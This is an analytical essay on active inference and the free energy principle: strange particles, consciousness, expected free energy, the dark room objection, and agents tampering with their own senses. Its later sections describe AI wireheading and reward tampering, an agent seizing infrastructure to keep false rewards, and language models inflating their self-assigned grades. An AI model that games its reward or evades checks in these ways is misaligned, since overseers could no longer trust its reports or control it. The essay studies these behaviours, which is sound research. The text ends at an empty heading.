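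Some active particles are large enough for the random disturbances in their parts to average out. Friston and colleagues prove that such a particle looks as if it minimizes expected free energy, seeking the sensations it prefers and information about their causes. A thermostat is also large enough to meet this condition, which makes it harder to defend the 2018 claim that choosing actions by their expected free energy sets living things apart from pendulums.

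They then define a further class, strange particles, whose actions affect their internal states only through their senses. If μ stands for the internal states, s for the sensory states and a for the active states, the flow of the internal states is f(s, μ) instead of f(s, a, μ). The internal states can then encode beliefs about the particle's own actions as well as about the outside world. A rat's muscles, for example, affect its brain through receptors in its muscles, joints and skin, so the brain has to infer what the muscles have done.

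Friston and colleagues illustrate this with a fish. To an observer, the fish seems to search for food, but from the fish's point of view, the water carries it along and delivers food to its mouth. A strange particle can therefore have beliefs about its actions without recognizing them as its own. Friston and colleagues suggest that more elaborate models would let an agent recognize itself as the cause of its actions. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) continues this work with the same definition, under which a person is also a particle.

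An old-fashioned thermostat seems to qualify as a strange particle. Its metal strip bends as the air cools and closes a switch, which turns on the heater. The heater affects the strip only by warming the air. The strip's bend depends on the temperature, which is some evidence of whether the heater has been on, so one can pair each bend with a probability that it has. If that pairing counts as a belief about one's own actions, the definition doesn't distinguish the rat from the thermostat. Friston and colleagues could require a strange particle to look further ahead, but they deliberately leave open how far.

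*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) distinguishes people from small particles by describing people as "precise agents", a term it applies to all agents that obey classical mechanics. Thermostats also obey classical mechanics, so this criterion may distinguish people from molecules but not from thermostats.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) takes a rival approach that uses only a system's outward behavior, not its internal states. It considers every combination of goals and beliefs that would fit that behavior, including beliefs about an environment very different from the real one. Work on the free energy principle usually looks for a single set of beliefs that relates to the system's actual environment. The rival approach allows us to describe a thermostat as having goals without claiming to have found them inside it. This makes the description less mysterious, but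 the difference between the thermostat and the rat then needs another explanation. Nave's work on metabolism offers one, that the rat, unlike the thermostat, has to keep rebuilding itself.

### What consciousness adds

Since Hohwy denies that self-evidencing alone makes a system conscious, he has to say what else is needed. He could instead have accepted what he calls biopsychism, the view that all self-evidencing systems are conscious to some extent. He rejects it because any consciousness a bacterium had would be very unlike ours. To get from a bacterium's consciousness to ours, a biopsychist would have to add facts about how brains work, and those facts would then provide the whole explanation.

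Hohwy starts instead from a list of features of human consciousness and looks for ways of self-evidencing that could explain each one. One feature is that experience can be detached from the senses, as in dreams and daydreams. An agent that compares possible actions already has some of the means for this detachment, because it has to set aside its current input and consider the input it would receive if it acted. Another feature is the first-person perspective. To work out what it would observe after acting, an agent has to represent itself as one cause among others, with its own position in the world. Hohwy also speculates that some systems represent how well their self-evidencing is going, and that this might give people their vague sense of existing.

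Hohwy's best evidence concerns binocular rivalry. When an experimenter shows a face to one eye and a house to the other, people usually see the face for a while, then the house, then the face again, though the images don't change. Hohwy thinks the brain expects the world to change, so its confidence in the face gradually falls. It then directs attention to the other eye's image to reduce its uncertainty, and the person sees the house. Neuroscientists can also explain the switch without appealing to expectations, because the neurons that respond to the face tire and stop suppressing the ones that respond to the house. Both explanations may be right if tiring is how the brain lowers its confidence, but then rivalry alone is little reason to prefer Hohwy's.

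In his 2026 book, Hohwy goes further, arguing that active inference is necessary for changes in what we are conscious of. He gives a special role to comparing possible actions, particularly in "agents of volatility" such as humans. Consciousness must require more than this comparison, because a car's navigation system compares routes the car never takes and tracks the car's position, but few people would call it conscious. Hohwy can reply that the navigation system doesn't organize itself, and that he is proposing a combination of features within self-organizing systems. But he grants that one can conceive of a creature that self-evidences in all these ways and has no experience.

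## How expected evidence selects actions, and the dark room objection

An agent comparing possible actions can't score them by the free energy of the resulting observations, because those observations haven't arrived yet. The cold rat's free energy fell to 0.15 nats after it turned on its lamp, but nobody could have calculated that figure before knowing the sensor's reading. When the rat was deciding whether to press the button, it had only predictions of what it might sense.

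Active inference therefore uses two scores. *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025) describes variational free energy as a measure of how well a plan has gone so far, and expected free energy as a measure of how well the agent expects it to go from here. Agents minimize variational free energy to perceive and expected free energy to act, and *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* calls this whole cycle self-evidencing.

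### Risk, ambiguity and information gain

Let π be a course of action, and let Q(o|π) and Q(s|π) be the probabilities that the agent gives to each observation o and each hidden cause s if it follows π. P(o) is the probability of the observation under the agent's prior preferences, and P(o|s) is its probability given the cause. The expected free energy is

G(π) = KL[Q(o|π) || P(o)] + Σ Q(s|π) H[P(o|s)]

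where H is entropy. The first term, called risk, measures how far the outcomes the agent predicts are from the ones it prefers. The second, called ambiguity, measures how uncertain the observation would be even if the agent knew the hidden cause. The best action has the lowest total.

Suppose, as an example with invented numbers, that a hungry rat has three options. It can stay in a dark corner, where it will certainly stay hungry. It can check a feeder that a keeper fills on 60% of mornings, where it can see at a glance whether there is food today. Or it can visit a machine that drops a pellet at random on 60% of visits. The rat's preferences are expressed as a probability of 0.9 for being fed and 0.1 for being hungry.

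| Action | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy | Average surprisal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the corner | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Check the keeper's feeder | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Visit the random machine | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |

The feeder and the machine have the same risk, because each feeds the rat 60% of the time. The machine is also ambiguous, because even someone who knew everything about it couldn't predict whether the next pellet would drop. A common rule is to choose each action with a probability proportional to e^−G. Under that rule the rat would check the feeder 61% of the time, visit the machine 31% of the time and stay in the corner 8% of the time.

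The last two columns come from an equivalent form of the same score:

G(π) = Σ Q(o|π) [−ln P(o)] − I(s; o)

The sum is the average surprisal of the outcomes, measured against the agent's preferences. I(s; o) is the mutual information between causes and observations, which here is the expected information gain, or how much the agent expects an observation to reduce its uncertainty about the causes. In this form, the feeder scores better than the machine because the rat learns something by looking.

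An agent reduces uncertainty when it perceives but seeks it out when it acts. Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2024) explain in *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* that the agent goes where its predictions are poor so that it can learn to make better ones.

They also warn of a "curiosity trap", in which an agent keeps choosing actions with random outcomes because it is always uncertain about them. The random machine could become such a trap if the rat's model treated the release of each pellet as a new hidden cause. The machine's ambiguity would then be 0 and its information gain 0.67 on every visit. Some versions of the score, including the one in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026), have a third term called novelty. It measures what the agent would learn about the lasting features of its model, such as how often the machine releases a pellet, and it shrinks as the agent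 learns them.

### An animal in a dark room

If animals minimize surprise, we might expect them to find a dark, quiet place and stay there. Nothing would happen, so nothing would surprise them, and they would starve. Since animals don't do this, the objection goes, they can't just be minimizing surprise.

Thornton, Friston and Clark discussed this dark room problem in 2012, as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. Thornton, the theorist, argues that the hypothesis that animals avoid surprise is either true by definition or plainly false. If we may credit an animal with any model we like, then whatever it does will count as avoiding surprise. If the probabilities are instead just the frequencies of its raw sensations, its best strategy is to block out sensation altogether, or to go to the least stimulating place and stay there.

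Friston replies that a dark room has low surprisal only for a creature that expects to be in one. The rat's corner has an average surprisal of 2.30 nats because the rat expects to be fed. For a creature with the opposite preferences, which assigns a probability of 0.9 to finding no food, the corner would have an expected free energy of 0.11, compared with 0.75 for the keeper's feeder and 1.42 for the machine. The creature would therefore usually stay in the corner. Friston points out that some animals have evolved to live in caves.

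This answers the simple form of the objection well, but it accepts the first half of Thornton's dilemma. Friston says that dark-room agents can exist only if they can exist, and that "the tautology here is deliberate", as it is in natural selection. The philosopher Clark is sympathetic but worries that the account is too accommodating, because it allows for a huge range of lifestyles and minds, distinguished by the expectations each creature starts with.

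### Whether preferences are predictions

*The Problems with Prediction*, by Sims, separates three complaints. The first is that surprise-minimizing agents should avoid all stimulation. Friston's reply answers this one. The second is that minimizing surprise can't account for the variety of animal behavior, such as playing and exploring. The third is that the theory becomes trivial once its defenders explain this variety by saying that evolution gave animals the right expectations.

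The complaint about richness reflects a worry about replacing desires with predictions. People often want things they think are unlikely. A patient may long to recover but give herself a 5% chance, and a theory that treated her wish as a prediction would seem to imply that she expects to recover. The formula for expected free energy avoids this mistake by using separate distributions for what the agent predicts, Q(o|π), and what it prefers, P(o). But the preferences are then not predictions in the ordinary sense. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* describes them as an optimism bias in the agent's model.

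Sims also notes that the available replies depend on the scope of the theory. Someone who applies it to all of life can say that evolution supplied the expectations, but has to explain how an organism without a brain minimizes surprise. Someone who applies it only to brains avoids that difficulty, but has less to say about where the expectations come from.

According to Pazem and colleagues, preferences could be inherited, like a preference for a certain body temperature, learned from others, like a bird's preference for the songs of its area, or written in by an engineer. Economists add preferences too, and a biologist could measure a rat's preferences independently, so adding them isn't a flaw in itself. But it does count against Friston's statement in the 2012 conversation that the free energy principle needs no help from other principles. We can't infer from surprise minimization alone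 that the rat wants food, so we have to learn that by studying the rat or its evolutionary history.

### Whether curiosity gets the agent out

The psychologists Sun and Firestone revived the objection in 2020, arguing that the standard replies could make the theory untestable and empty. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues answered that an agent that minimizes surprise over a long period has to be curious. Leaving the dark room may increase its prediction error for a while, but what it learns will help it avoid larger errors later. They pointed to the information gain in expected free energy, which they said arises naturally from the mathematics and isn't an ad hoc addition.

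Suppose the rat in the example didn't care whether it was fed, so that its preferences gave each outcome a probability of 0.5. The corner and the machine would each have an expected free energy of 0.69, but the keeper's feeder would have 0.02, so the rat would be most likely to look in the feeder.

But this kind of curiosity runs out. Once the rat has looked in the feeder, it has nothing more to learn there until the next morning. In a cage that never changed, it would eventually know everything, and every place, including the corner, would have the same score. Curiosity can also be too weak to begin with, as it is for the creature that prefers to find no food. Information gain can get an agent out of a dark room, but whether the agent goes back depends on its preferences and on whether the world keeps changing.

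Sun and Firestone also objected that some of what draws us out of dark rooms, such as riding rollercoasters and reading poetry, isn't useful exploration, even in the long run. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain such cases in detail. They don't consider this a failure because, like Hohwy, they think that experiments can test only particular models built with the free energy principle. But this gives Sun and Firestone much of what they wanted, since a successful model of eye movements, for example, wouldn't show that animals only ever minimize surprise.

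### Learning to play Tetris by avoiding surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built and tested agents that minimize surprise, without giving them any preferences in advance. In each round of a game, an agent fitted a simple probability model to the situations it had met so far in that round. Its only reward for each situation it reached was the logarithm of that situation's probability under the model, so it scored best by staying in familiar situations.

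In Tetris, the surprise-minimizing agent learned to play almost perfectly and stopped losing. It did as well as an agent that Berseth and colleagues had trained directly to avoid losing. New pieces keep falling, so a player who does nothing soon faces a cluttered board unlike anything earlier in the round. Clearing rows keeps the board familiar. Agents that sought novelty made increasingly varied piles of blocks, and their scores got worse. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, the surprise-minimizing agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated human figure sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge.

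Berseth and colleagues chose these worlds because they are unstable: disruptive things happen even if the agent does nothing. They write that their method may find a trivial solution in a static world. To gauge instability, they compared how varied an agent's experience was when it minimized surprise, sought novelty or acted at random. Most of the Atari games they examined lacked the clear sign of instability that Tetris and Doom showed, so they expected the method to do poorly in those games.

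These results weaken the dark room objection but don't remove it. They show that avoiding surprise can produce skilled behavior without any built-in preference for winning. But in another test world, enemies chase the agent through a haunted house, and the least surprising strategy is to reach a safe room that they can't enter. The agent didn't explore enough to find this room until Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting new places. With the bonus, it accepted more surprise early on in return for much less later, as Seth and colleagues would predict, but it used this exploration to find somewhere quiet and stay there.

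The designers also influenced what the agents found surprising. When they started an agent's record with a picture of a checkerboard, the agent tried to build a checkerboard out of Tetris pieces. They add that the choice of what an agent can observe strongly affects its behavior, which raises the question of whether an agent would tamper with its own senses. In both cases the designers set goals without writing down a reward for the task.

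### An agent that always chose "down"

Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing deep active inference*, tested agents that used neural networks to calculate expected free energy. Each agent saw images of a square, an ellipse or a heart, and could move the shape up, down, left or right. It had to bring squares to the bottom left corner and the other shapes to the bottom right. The reward depended on where the shape crossed the bottom edge, and the agent lost a point if the shape hadn't crossed it after 50 moves.

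Champion and colleagues tried five versions of the score and three ways of choosing actions from it. Only agents whose score consisted entirely of reward solved the task. An agent that minimized expected free energy almost always chose "down". Its model predicted the result of moving down with high confidence and the results of the other three moves with low confidence. Since shapes were equally likely to start on either side, moving straight down earned an average reward of zero, which was better than running out of time. Adding even 1% of the extra term to a reward-maximizing agent's score sharply reduced the reward it earned.

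In the version that led to "down", the extra term, which Champion and colleagues call information gain, measured the gap between the next state the agent predicted and the state it inferred after seeing the next image. The agent minimized this gap, so it did best by repeating the one move it could already predict. A large expected change of belief therefore made an action less attractive, whereas in the standard formula it makes an action more attractive. An approximation the researchers made in calculating the term reversed its sign. One of the other versions they tried did favor actions that reduced uncertainty, but its training broke down numerically in the run for which they give details.

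The experiment is therefore poor evidence against the standard formula but a clear example of the dark room problem. An agent that tried to keep its predictions accurate found a single action it could predict and stopped learning about the others. Champion and colleagues conclude that how to formulate the term for such agents is still an open question.

### Whether expected free energy follows from the principle

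Seth and colleagues' reply works only if the information gain follows from the free energy principle. If theorists added it to make agents curious, it is as much a separate assumption as the preference for food. Many introductions imply that it follows from the principle. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025), for example, defines expected free energy as the total variational free energy an agent expects from a course of action.

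The feeder shows that this can't be right. Free energy is never below surprisal, so its average can't be below the average surprisal, which is 0.98 nats for the keeper's feeder. Yet the expected free energy of checking the feeder is 0.31 nats. The difference is the information gain, which the standard formula subtracts and which averaging does not produce. If the rat scored its options by their average free energy, and its beliefs after each observation were exact, the feeder would be no better than the machine. A rat with no preferences, scoring the same way, would give all three options 0.69 and have no reason to leave the corner.

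Kenny (2026) makes this case in detail in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*. He finds that the usual derivation relies on two approximations. The first treats the agent's beliefs about future causes as the same whatever it observes. The second replaces the agent's model of the future with the product of its approximate beliefs and its preferences. If both held exactly, observations would carry no information about their causes, so the information gain, which is what makes the result attractive, would be zero. Several of the surveys and tutorials he cites present the formula as a definition, without deriving it.

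Without the approximations, Kenny instead finds that the average free energy of future observations equals the KL divergence between the future states the agent predicts and those its model makes probable, plus the entropy of the observations it predicts. The entropy term penalises actions with more varied predicted observations, which pushes the agent back towards the dark room.

Kenny proposes dropping the entropy term and using the divergence alone. An agent with a task can compare the states it predicts under each course of action with the states it prefers, and choose the course that brings the two closest together. The same kind of divergence, applied to past observations, is variational free energy, so perception and action share one criterion. Kenny concludes that active inference needs neither expected free energy nor the free energy principle. He argues that minimizing the divergence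 tends to make agents seek information, though he can't guarantee it. His argument is mathematical, and he reports no experiments.

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, try to keep expected free energy but connect it to the principle differently. They prove that if an agent's model contains extra "epistemic priors", then by minimizing ordinary variational free energy the agent can minimize expected free energy plus a cost for changing its beliefs. These priors give a higher probability to plans that keep many states open, to states that produce clear observations, and to observations from which the agent would learn something.

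They tested the priors in three simulated worlds. In the T-maze, the reward is in one of two arms, and a cue elsewhere shows which. The second maze also has a cue, but chance affects where the agent ends up, and the agent can settle for a small, safe reward. In DoorKey, the agent has to find a key and unlock a door. The table shows how often each planner succeeded.

| Planner | Visits to the T-maze cue | Success in T-maze | Success in maze with chance | Success in DoorKey |
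|---|---|---|---|---|
| With epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Without them, but with a correction for chance | 0% | 52% | 17% | 89% |
| With neither | 0% | 48% | 0% | 4% |
| Standard expected free energy | 100% | 100% | 61% | Could not run |

The priors clearly help when the agent has to go out of its way for information. They made no difference in DoorKey, where the agent sees the key and the door as it moves around. The standard method did worse in the maze that involved chance because it scores fixed sequences of actions. It couldn't represent a plan to look at the cue and then go wherever the cue pointed, so it undervalued looking.

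The proof doesn't settle whether curiosity follows from the free energy principle, because Nuijten and colleagues chose the epistemic priors so that the proof would yield expected free energy. These priors also depend on the agent's own current beliefs, which is unusual for a prior. Explaining why an agent should value information now requires explaining why the agent should have these priors.

A more ordinary explanation of curiosity is that information helps an agent get something it already wants. In the T-maze, looking at the cue can raise an agent's chance of finding the reward from 50% to 100%, so a planner that let its later moves depend on what the cue showed would visit it just to get the reward. The planners without epistemic priors ignored the cue because their plans couldn't depend on it. But this explanation gives a rat that wants nothing no reason to leave its corner, and it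 doesn't explain why people read poetry.

Some engineers control robots without predicting future observations. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026) presents one such method, AICON, in which the robot follows whichever change would currently bring it closest to its goal. The paper describes AICON as a version of active inference in a broad sense, because perception and action share an objective and the goal takes the place of prior preferences. But the robot has no single generative model.

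### Which model the evidence supports

This complicates the claim that action is self-evidencing. A rat that goes to the feeder makes its observations more likely to match its preferences, and so produces evidence for a model on which it is usually fed. But it uses a different model to predict what will happen in the corner, where it is certain that it will stay hungry. If the rat is a model of its world, as Hohwy holds, he needs to say whether it is the model on which it is usually fed or the one it uses to make predictions.

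He could answer that they are parts of one model, which makes being fed probable in general and hunger certain in that particular corner. This works for a rat that eats on most days, but not for one that has gone hungry half the time and knows it, but whose preferences still give being fed a probability of 0.9. No single set of probabilities can both describe this rat's life accurately and contain its preferences. As with the thermometer reading, the rat's actions mainly support a bystander's hypothesis about the rat.

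A rat that checks the feeder to see whether the keeper has been, by contrast, is gathering evidence in the everyday sense, about the feeder. It may find that the keeper hasn't been, which may count against a model on which the rat is usually fed. An agent may need to look for information like this to survive, but the information is evidence for the agent's own existence only indirectly, through the meals it helps the agent find.

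## Whether a surprise-minimizing agent would tamper with its own senses

A rat that hides in a dark corner still correctly senses that the corner is dark and that it is hungry. Friston's reply to the dark room objection depends on this, because the rat expects to be fed and its hunger keeps surprising it. But if the rat could make its brain receive the signals of a full stomach, it could sit in the corner and starve with hardly any surprise, so Friston's reply doesn't cover this case.

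Faking a signal is also different from changing the condition it measures. When the rat turns on a heat lamp, its internal sensor reads "warm" because the rat is warm, so the reading is still good evidence. If the rat faked the reading instead, it would be deceiving itself.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of agent would fake their own observations. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses that can replace any observation with any other. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and writes a program for the box. The agents are idealized, with unlimited computing power, and Ring and Orseau offer arguments about them rather than full proofs.

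A reward-seeking agent, whose reward arrives as part of its observations, will program the box to output the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it will start using the box by the time its probability that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r). For an agent that normally gets half the maximum reward, this threshold is two-thirds.

A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is to make certain observations, will use the box whenever that is quicker than reaching the goal in the world. A prediction-seeking agent, which tries to predict its next observation, will have the box produce a simple sequence and block out the world, which might cause prediction errors. The prediction-seeking agent is the closest of Ring and Orseau's agents to one that only minimizes surprise.

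The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception and mostly leaves the box alone. It tries to minimize the probability that its prior beliefs gave to its whole history of observations. That probability is the model evidence, which a self-evidencing agent tries to maximize, so the two have opposite goals. Every environment in Ring and Orseau's setting is deterministic, so the agent learns from each surprising observation by ruling out some environments. The box returns only what the agent programmed it to produce, so its output reveals nothing about the world beyond it.

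Active inference combines these aims, because expected free energy favors both preferred observations and information. It has no separate reward signal. Sajid, Ball and colleagues, in *Active inference: demystified and compared*, treat a reward as one more observation that the agent may prefer. If the agent's preferences are about observations, it has the same reason as the reward-seeking agent to use the box. Whether it does depends on whether its interest in information is strong enough to stop it.

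### A rat that can jam its thermometer

In this constructed example, a rat on a cold night can either shelter in its nest or jam its internal sensor so that it always reads "warm". If the rat shelters, its body has a 0.9 probability of being warm, and the working sensor is right 95% of the time. If it jams the sensor, it stays out in the cold, and its body has only a 0.2 probability of being warm. The rat's prior preferences give "warm" a probability of 0.95, where "warm" could describe either the sensor's reading or the body itself. The table shows the expected free energy in both cases.

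| Preferences about | Action | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | Jam the sensor | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Readings | Shelter | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| The body | Jam the sensor | 1.91 | 0 | 1.91 |
| The body | Shelter | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

With preferences about readings, the rat jams the sensor. Sheltering would produce a "warm" reading with a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, while jamming produces one for certain. With preferences about the body, the risk of jamming is

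0.2 ln (0.2 / 0.95) + 0.8 ln (0.8 / 0.05) ≈ 1.91

and the rat shelters.

The jammed sensor reads "warm" at every temperature, so its reading is never uncertain and it has no ambiguity. For the same reason, the rat learns nothing from the readings. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* explains minimizing ambiguity as a preference for "unambiguous and informative outcomes", such as those that follow switching on a light in the dark, but a jammed sensor's readings are unambiguous and uninformative.

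The formula credits sheltering with about 0.21 nats of information and jamming with none. But the readings have an average surprisal of 0.46 nats if the rat shelters and 0.05 if it jams, a difference of 0.41 nats. Information would have to count about twice as much as it does in the formula for the rat to choose sheltering. So curiosity, which Seth and colleagues used to answer the dark room objection, isn't enough to keep this rat from jamming.

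A better defense is that animals have more than one sense. Suppose the rat has a second, equally accurate sensor that it can't reach. With the same preferences about each reading, jamming the first sensor now scores about 2.03 and sheltering about 0.65, so the rat shelters even though it has no preferences about its body. If it could jam both sensors, jamming would score 0.10, and the rat would do that instead. The problem is therefore limited to agents that can corrupt every sensor that would reveal the tampering.

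### Preferences about the world

Computer scientists working on artificial agents have proposed the solution in the lower half of the table. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) started from his own motives. He wanted his dogs to be happy. He couldn't see or hear them, but he judged from his model of the world, which he had inferred from earlier observations, that they were resting in the kitchen and were reasonably happy. A fake picture of happy dogs wouldn't give him what he wanted.

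Hibbard then designed a simple agent that scores a point whenever its action matches a hidden variable. The variable follows a repeating pattern, but a random error disturbs it on 1% of steps, so the agent has to keep watching to know where the variable is in the pattern. The agent can set its own observations, but Hibbard proved that it won't, because doing so would make its estimates worse and lower its expected score. He points out that in a deterministic world, an agent that had learned the pattern would no longer value watching.

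Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish optimizing the state of the world from optimizing the evidence about it. A chess program whose goal is a sensor reading that reports a win can alter its sensors, while one whose goal is a winning position has to play well. The usual name for this kind of tampering is "wireheading". In a small simulation, their reward-maximizing agent always chose a state in which its sensors reported the maximum reward, whatever the true reward was.

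In research on active inference, *Normative active inference* (2025) places preferences on outcomes, *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) places them on states, and *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* places them on the paths of external states. The choice often makes little difference. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* lets researchers replace risk over states with risk over outcomes if there is close to zero divergence between what the agent will believe about the hidden state after an observation and what it would believe if its preferences were true. In the example, this divergence is about 0.01 nats for sheltering and 1.91 nats for jamming, so the replacement fails in the case where the agent tampers with its senses.

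Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, show that someone who relies on the link between the two versions can't choose preferences about readings freely, because the preferred states and the sensor's accuracy together determine them. With a sensor that is right 60% of the time, for example, a preference for one reading 80% of the time would require the two states to have probabilities of 2 and −1, which is impossible. The rat's preferences about readings are only just possible for its working sensor, because they amount to preferring to be warm all the time. They are impossible for the jammed sensor, which reads "warm" 100% of the time whatever the rat prefers. So a rat with those preferences has to treat a reading as desirable apart from what it indicates about the body.

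Preferences about the body are therefore the sensible choice, but they cause a difficulty for Hohwy, who writes that, technically, "to self-evidence is simply to maximise the marginal likelihood" (the model evidence). Jamming does this better than sheltering because its readings have lower surprisal. A rat that shelters because it cares about its body gives up evidence, in this narrow sense, to stay warm.

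The same gap appears in a proposal for designing AI systems. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent's well-being as the log evidence for its model, and notes that active inference models usually treat an agent's body as external to it. If the rat's evidence consists of its sensor readings, a rat with a jammed sensor has very high well-being by this definition, even while it freezes. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an artificial agent trying to raise people's well-being in this sense might sometimes deceive them.

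### What the rat has to know

Preferences about the body protect the rat only if its model includes how jamming affects the body. In the example, the rat shelters because it expects an 80% chance of being cold after jamming. If its model wrongly predicted a 90% chance of being warm, jamming would score 0.02 and the rat would jam. It would switch from sheltering to jamming when the predicted chance of being warm rose above about 75%.

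Even an accurate model doesn't fully protect against tampering. On a mild night, the rat might have an 80% chance of staying warm without shelter. Jamming would then score 0.14 and sheltering would still score 0.22, so the rat would jam the sensor even though its body would be colder on average. The ambiguity term causes this because it penalizes a working sensor for its occasional errors but doesn't penalize a jammed one. Hibbard's agent avoids this because its later actions depend on what it sees, whereas the rat makes a single choice and never uses the reading.

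The rat could also forget what it did. Suppose it jams the sensor, correctly thinks that it has a 20% chance of being warm, and then takes the "warm" reading at face value. By Bayes' rule, its belief that it is warm rises to

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83

A rat that learned from this belief would conclude that jamming is fairly safe.

Everitt and Hutter doubt that designers can usually specify how an agent's actions corrupt its sensors, especially when the agent represents the world in a way they can't read. They suggest instead that an agent should avoid actions that it expects, on average, to change its beliefs about what is valuable. In their example, deciding to look inside a fridge shouldn't change your belief that there is milk in it, though seeing milk should. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes breaks the rule. A similar rule about bodily states would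 stop the forgetful rat if it could foresee its mistake, because it would expect jamming to raise its belief that it was warm from 20% to 83%. But such a rule would have to be added to free-energy minimization, and Everitt and Hutter proved their result only for an agent that acts once.

### Whether self-deception is fatal

A biologist might reply that sensory tampering isn't a problem, because animals that fool themselves about their temperature freeze to death. The risk of death could give a rat a reason not to jam its temperature sense, or death could just remove the rats that do.

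Death could give the rat a reason to leave its sensor alone. Suppose that half of all rats with cold bodies die during the night and that a dead rat has no readings. Suppose also that the rat's preferences give "no reading" a probability of 0.001, taken from the probability of "cold". Jamming now scores about 2.12 and sheltering about 0.36, even though the preferences are only about readings. So survival can constrain what the agent is trying to do, but only if jamming is dangerous and the rat foresees that it may die. Neither survival nor its preferences would give the rat a reason to leave its sensor alone in a heated cage.

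Ring and Orseau reached a similar conclusion when they made their agents mortal by letting the environment rewrite an agent's code. The reward-seeking agent still uses the delusion box. In the case they analyze, it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because the box will supply the maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact. It can use the box safely because it has to fake only the reward, not its other observations. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, since watching for danger causes prediction errors and blocking out the world keeps it from seeing danger. The goal-seeking agent may first find a safe place, perhaps by hiding or eliminating threats, and use the box there.

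The threat of death can make tampering more dangerous to others. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) suggests that an artificial agent might need to control all infrastructure to keep receiving false rewards. The same paper argues that an agent unsure whether tampering works would benefit from testing it.

Natural selection works differently because it acts on populations. Under the same assumptions about cold bodies, if 100 rats jam their sensors and 100 shelter, about 8 of the first group and 77 of the second will be alive after five cold nights. The 8 survivors still have the same objective and will jam their sensors again on the sixth night. If young rats inherit these tendencies, later generations will mostly shelter. They may do so because they have preferences about their bodies, because they have several senses, or just because they can't reach their sensors.

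Friston's derivation resembles this second kind of constraint, since it starts from systems that have lasted and describes how they must have behaved. It therefore gives no reason for an individual rat to leave its sensor alone. Hohwy can't easily make natural selection part of self-evidencing, because he denies that organisms evolved self-evidencing to be fitter. He can say that selection has shaped animals' preferences, but then selection, not the maximization of evidence, explains why animals rarely fake their own sensations.

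A 1954 experiment suggests that selection left at least one gap. James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current themselves. Hibbard mentions that rats neglected eating to do this. Their ancestors never had such a switch, so selection could not have protected them against it. The experiment doesn't show that the rats believed they were well fed, since the current may only have made them want more of it.

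Selection also has to depend on something other than the corrupted signal. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own work. The grade was the reward in one condition, while in another the models still graded themselves but the reward came from an outside measure. When one model's own grades were its reward for writing summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05. With an outside measure as the reward and no self-grading, quality was about 0.20. The models still inflated their grades when the grades didn't affect the reward, but much less.

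The models didn't need to understand that they were cheating. Training strengthened whatever raised the reward, and giving high grades raised it most reliably. This resembles natural selection if survival depended on an animal's temperature sensor rather than the actual temperature. In the wild, frost kills a rat whatever its sensor reads, so survival is a check on self-deception. Training lacked that check because the grade was the reward.

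### Painkillers, unopened letters and false scales

People often interfere with their own signals, mostly without harm. A woman with a broken ankle takes a painkiller, which stops the pain without mending the bone. She knows this, so she keeps her weight off the ankle. She seems to have preferences of both kinds, because she wants to be free of pain and wants her ankle to heal. The pill would be dangerous if pain were her only guide to the state of her ankle, or if she forgot she had taken it. Ring and Orseau compare their reward-seeking agent to a drug user, but add that the agent, unlike the drug user, keeps its ability to reason.

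An agent can avoid bad news without tampering with its senses. A man who is afraid to open a letter containing his test results learns nothing while it stays closed, so his estimate of the probability that he is ill should not change. The information he would gain counts in favor of opening it under expected free energy, but if he dislikes bad news strongly enough, the formula can still favor leaving it closed. If his preference were about his health rather than the news, he would usually open the letter, because he could then get treatment.

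Self-deception is closer to jamming, but it is hard to do on purpose. Someone who sets her bathroom scale three kilograms too low, and remembers doing so, will add three kilograms to whatever it shows. The trick works only if she forgets and takes the reading at face value, as the rat did with its jammed sensor. People can also enjoy false input without being fooled by it, as they do when watching films. Hibbard says that when he watches a film, he updates his model of a make-believe world and leaves his model of the real world alone.

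Everitt and Hutter connect their two kinds of agent to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user the most pleasant delusions but make them useless to the real world. They say that an agent that maximizes its reward signal would enter the machine, while one that cares about the state of the world would not. If the machine also kept its users alive and healthy, someone who still refused to enter would be giving up a lifetime of preferred observations for a reason other than survival. An account of action based on preferred observations would have trouble explaining this choice unless it also included preferences about the world.

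## Changing the environment to match expectations

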